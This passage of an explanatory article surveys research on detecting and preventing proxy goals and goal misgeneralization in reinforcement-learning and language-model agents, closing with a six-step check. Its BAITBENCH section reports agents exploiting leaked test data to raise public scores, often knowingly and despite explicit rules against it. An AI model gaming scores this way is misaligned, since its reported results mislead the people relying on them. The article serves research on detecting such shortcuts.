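p_agt(τ) = the probability of τ for an agent with some goal, averaged over possible goals

p_dev(τ) = the probability of τ for a device that reacts to its surroundings without a goal, averaged over possible devices

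If the reward is low but p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ), the agent is probably pursuing something other than the intended goal. The researchers tested this on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths to the goal's old position had an average −log p of 14.1 under p_agt and 30 under p_dev. A smaller value means a more probable path, so the method correctly classified these paths as goal-directed. Random paths had values of 72 and 69, which correctly indicated a breakdown. The method needs a list of possible goals, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

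### Examining the reward instead of the agent

Some systems learn their reward from people instead of taking it from a game's code. A network called a reward model predicts how much people would approve of an outcome, and the agent trains on its predictions. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied saliency methods to reward models. They argue that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve it, so a reward model may be easier to understand than a policy.

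The researchers trained their models to predict the true reward in recordings of expert play, which should be easier than learning from human judgements. In one task, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The model saw one picture from before each move and one from after, and gradient maps showed that it relied almost entirely on the later picture. This was odd because an agent that has reached the goal covers it up, so only the earlier picture shows where the goal was.

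Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal square was visible, and tested this with invented images. The model predicted a reward close to 1 when there was no goal, about 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them, and a negative reward when there were many. It had learned to penalise visible goals instead of rewarding the agent for reaching one.

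Yet agents trained on this faulty model did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even on a grid with two goals. Different reward functions can favour the same behaviour. For example, the best policy does not change if the reward becomes

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the situations before and after action a, and Φ is any function of the situation. The extra terms can change the saliency map a great deal without affecting what the agent should do. The fault could still matter elsewhere. If touching some object removed every goal square, this model would reward the agent for touching it.

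The team also trained reward models for two Atari games. Blur maps highlighted the ball in Breakout but the displayed score in Seaquest. They differed because Seaquest updates its score display at the moment of the reward, so the model can detect the reward from the change in digits alone, whereas Breakout updates its display one step later. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

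The maps had shown what each reward model relied on, but the effect on agents was less clear. Seaquest agents trained on the model's predictions scored 712 with the display and 540 without it, a drop of 24%. Agents trained on the true reward dropped 47%, from 1,746 to 934. Since removing the display also hurt agents that didn't use the reward model, the 24% drop may have little to do with the model's flaw.

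Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give "a false sense of security", since the methods are not guaranteed to reveal problems. In a case like CoinRun, examining the reward would not reveal any problem, because the reward was correct.

### Readable rules and predicted goals

Researchers produced the readable Pong agent by converting a network into a decision tree. SYMPOL, described in Marton's *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), trains the tree itself as the policy, so there is no conversion step that could alter the agent's behaviour. Its trees average about 50 nodes, compared with the 1,000 Marton gives for VIPER, the conversion method used for Pong.

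Marton's thesis includes a case study in which a decision tree's rules show that the policy ignores the goal's position. This is stronger evidence than a dark patch on a saliency map, because the policy can't depend on the goal's position if its rules never use it, directly or through another input. But the rules are easy to read only when each input means something on its own, and a tree that compares the brightness of single Atari pixels would be very hard to read.

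Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with another goal object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

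The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, based on the agent's choices in other pairs rather than on its training. These scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

To predict choices from training, they used a simple model of how much an agent comes to value each feature. After one stage of training on a goal with features φ, starting from zero, the value of another object with features φ′ is proportional to

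φ′ · SSᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

where the matrix S describes how strongly the agent responds to each feature. Suppose shape has a strength of 2, colour has a strength of 1, and the features don't interact. After training on a red cross, the lower part of the formula is 2² + 1² = 5. A blue cross then has 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring has 1/5, so the agent should prefer the blue cross.

This model used 57 shared parameters for a larger set of 298 agents and predicted choices better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Although they had fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also worked for agents trained in two stages. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, so testing an agent only on its latest task could miss them.

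It is unclear how far the predictions extend beyond these mazes. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in their own maze, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The model also needs a list of relevant features in advance, and "move right" in CoinRun isn't a feature of any object.

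### Training on the cases that separate the goals

More varied training can prevent some proxy goals. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

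*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to prevent a proxy goal. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels and a mouse can earn at most 1 per level. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets only within 0.02 of the best possible average may therefore produce this mouse.

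Their alternative uses regret, the gap between what a policy π earns in a level θ and what the best policy would earn there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward, whatever mix of the available levels it meets later.

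They tested the idea in three maze games. For ordinary training to work, the two goals had to differ in about 10% of levels in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest method worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. But it used an algorithm that solved each maze to find the highest achievable reward, which is rarely possible in practice. When it had to estimate that reward, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

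Minimax regret does not require anyone to name the proxy goal, but it needs levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, or a way of generating them, and a reward that is correct in those levels. It would help in CoinRun if the adversary could move the coin. It would not correct the reward in Kangaroo, which favours punching.

### Shortcuts in language-model agents

Language-model agents are programs in which a chatbot-style model also takes actions, such as searching the web or running code. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually benefit from Python. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a label resembling a web index reference. They then added the cue to maths problems.

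On one set of maths problems, the label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so someone checking just the answers could easily have missed the shortcut. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, caused fewer extra searches on the same problems but lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The researchers also varied how often the formatting cue appeared with a search task in training. On the harder maths problems, the cue added 21.7 percentage points to the search rate when the match was perfect, 11.7 points at 80% and nothing at 70%. It added 1.4 points at 60% and 2.1 at 50%, which is probably noise. The shortcut seems to disappear somewhere between 80% and 70%, but this result comes from one cue and one training run per setting. In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels made a large difference, so no single share of exceptions is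 safe in every setting.

Cues attached to the maths problems did not produce a similar habit of running Python. The model improved at the factual questions but hardly at all at maths, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. That is plausible, though two tools are not much evidence. Penalising the model whenever a second model judged a tool call unnecessary removed almost all of the effect. Developers can apply this penalty without knowing the cue, but they must first suspect that tool choice is the problem.

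*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data that agents had to analyse. Seven agents built prediction models and tried to improve their scores on a public test set. In one task, the same devices or users appeared in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up a device's usual result instead of learning a general pattern. A hidden test set contained only new devices, so the lookup was useless there.

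Two language models judged the runs and found shortcuts in 57.1% of them on average. The rate was 82.5% in the lookup task and 72.5% in one with near-duplicate data, but only 16.3% in a third task, where the labels were random and a legitimate score would be near chance.

In half of the runs, the agents were told only to improve the public score, so taking the shortcut was arguably what they had been asked to do. The other half added an explicit rule against such shortcuts, which lowered the average rate of shortcut-taking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The runs with the rule are better evidence that the agents put the score ahead of the task's purpose.

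Unlike Atari agents, these agents leave written records. In the runs that both judges counted as shortcuts, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time. Reading the records may reveal more than a saliency map would. But the judges also saw the hidden test scores, which usually revealed the shortcut. Prasad and colleagues released annotated records of runs with shortcuts. Mixing these with records of runs without shortcuts and withholding the scores could provide the blind test that planted-cue studies of game agents lack.

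### A six-step check

None of these studies sets out a complete procedure for finding proxy goals, so the steps below combine what they suggest. The example is Pong because researchers have already carried out most of the steps there, although the Pong agent's fault is relying on a spurious cue rather than pursuing a proxy goal.

| Step | In Pong | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| List features that go together in training | The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6% | 100,000 frames of play and a program that locates objects |
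| Use saliency to rank the suspects | The maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the opponent stays on the list | 256 altered frames for each blur map |
| Word a claim that a test could disprove | If the opponent stops away from the ball's height, the agent will move towards the opponent's height | Careful thought, but no computing |
| Build a version that separates the cue from the goal | Against the lazy opponent, the average PPO score falls from 16.0 to −12.6 | Finding and editing the right memory cells |
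| Compare with people or a control agent | People score about the same in both versions, and agents trained on the altered game average 18.1 | Volunteers, or a new training run of about 11 hours |
| Retrain and retest | Without the opponent in its input, the readable agent scores 17.5 and can play when the opponent is hidden | About 6 hours for each training run, plus the tests |

The training times are for Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents on one computer. Each CoinRun training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so training three control agents and three repaired ones would take about 180 hours.

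For a proxy goal, the list in the first step should also include outcomes and directions. In CoinRun, it would include reaching the end, touching the wall and moving right, which all coincide with getting the coin. This step matters most, because the later steps test only what is on the list. It also depends most on a person's imagination, and there is no obvious point when the list is complete.

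The saliency step is the easiest to skip. A low saliency ranking does not rule out a cue, and Pong has so few objects that a researcher could test each one directly. Saliency maps are more useful when there are many candidate cues and each test takes a lot of work.

In the third step, it helps to also write down a rival claim and record whatever would distinguish the two, such as where the Pong agent's paddle goes. For CoinRun, the rival claims were "move to the wall" and "move right". Moving the coin could not distinguish them, so the researchers needed the permeable wall.

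The comparison in the fifth step shows whether the altered game is still playable. A control agent is usually better for this than a few volunteers. The final step needs several training runs, since agents with the same design can learn different shortcuts. It should also include a repeat of the whole check, because the new agent may rely on another cue once the first is removed.

### Why passing is not proof

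Passing the check rules out only the goals that would have made the agent fail it. Suppose a new CoinRun agent finds the coin wherever it is. Its goal might be to get the coin, or to get anything yellow. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until a level contains another yellow object, so a tester has to think of including one.

Rare conflicts are also easy to miss. If an agent passes 300 random levels, researchers can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such levels. But a test of 300 levels has only about a 3% chance of revealing a proxy goal that causes failure in one level out of 10,000. The calculation assumes that the test levels resemble the situations the agent will meet after deployment, and often nobody knows whether they do.

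Repeating a test can also matter, because Prasad and colleagues found that the same agent took a shortcut on some tasks but not on others with an identical structure. One run without a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the next run will avoid it too. The minimax-regret proof avoids this sampling problem by covering every mix of the available levels, but it does not extend to situations that the training software cannot produce.
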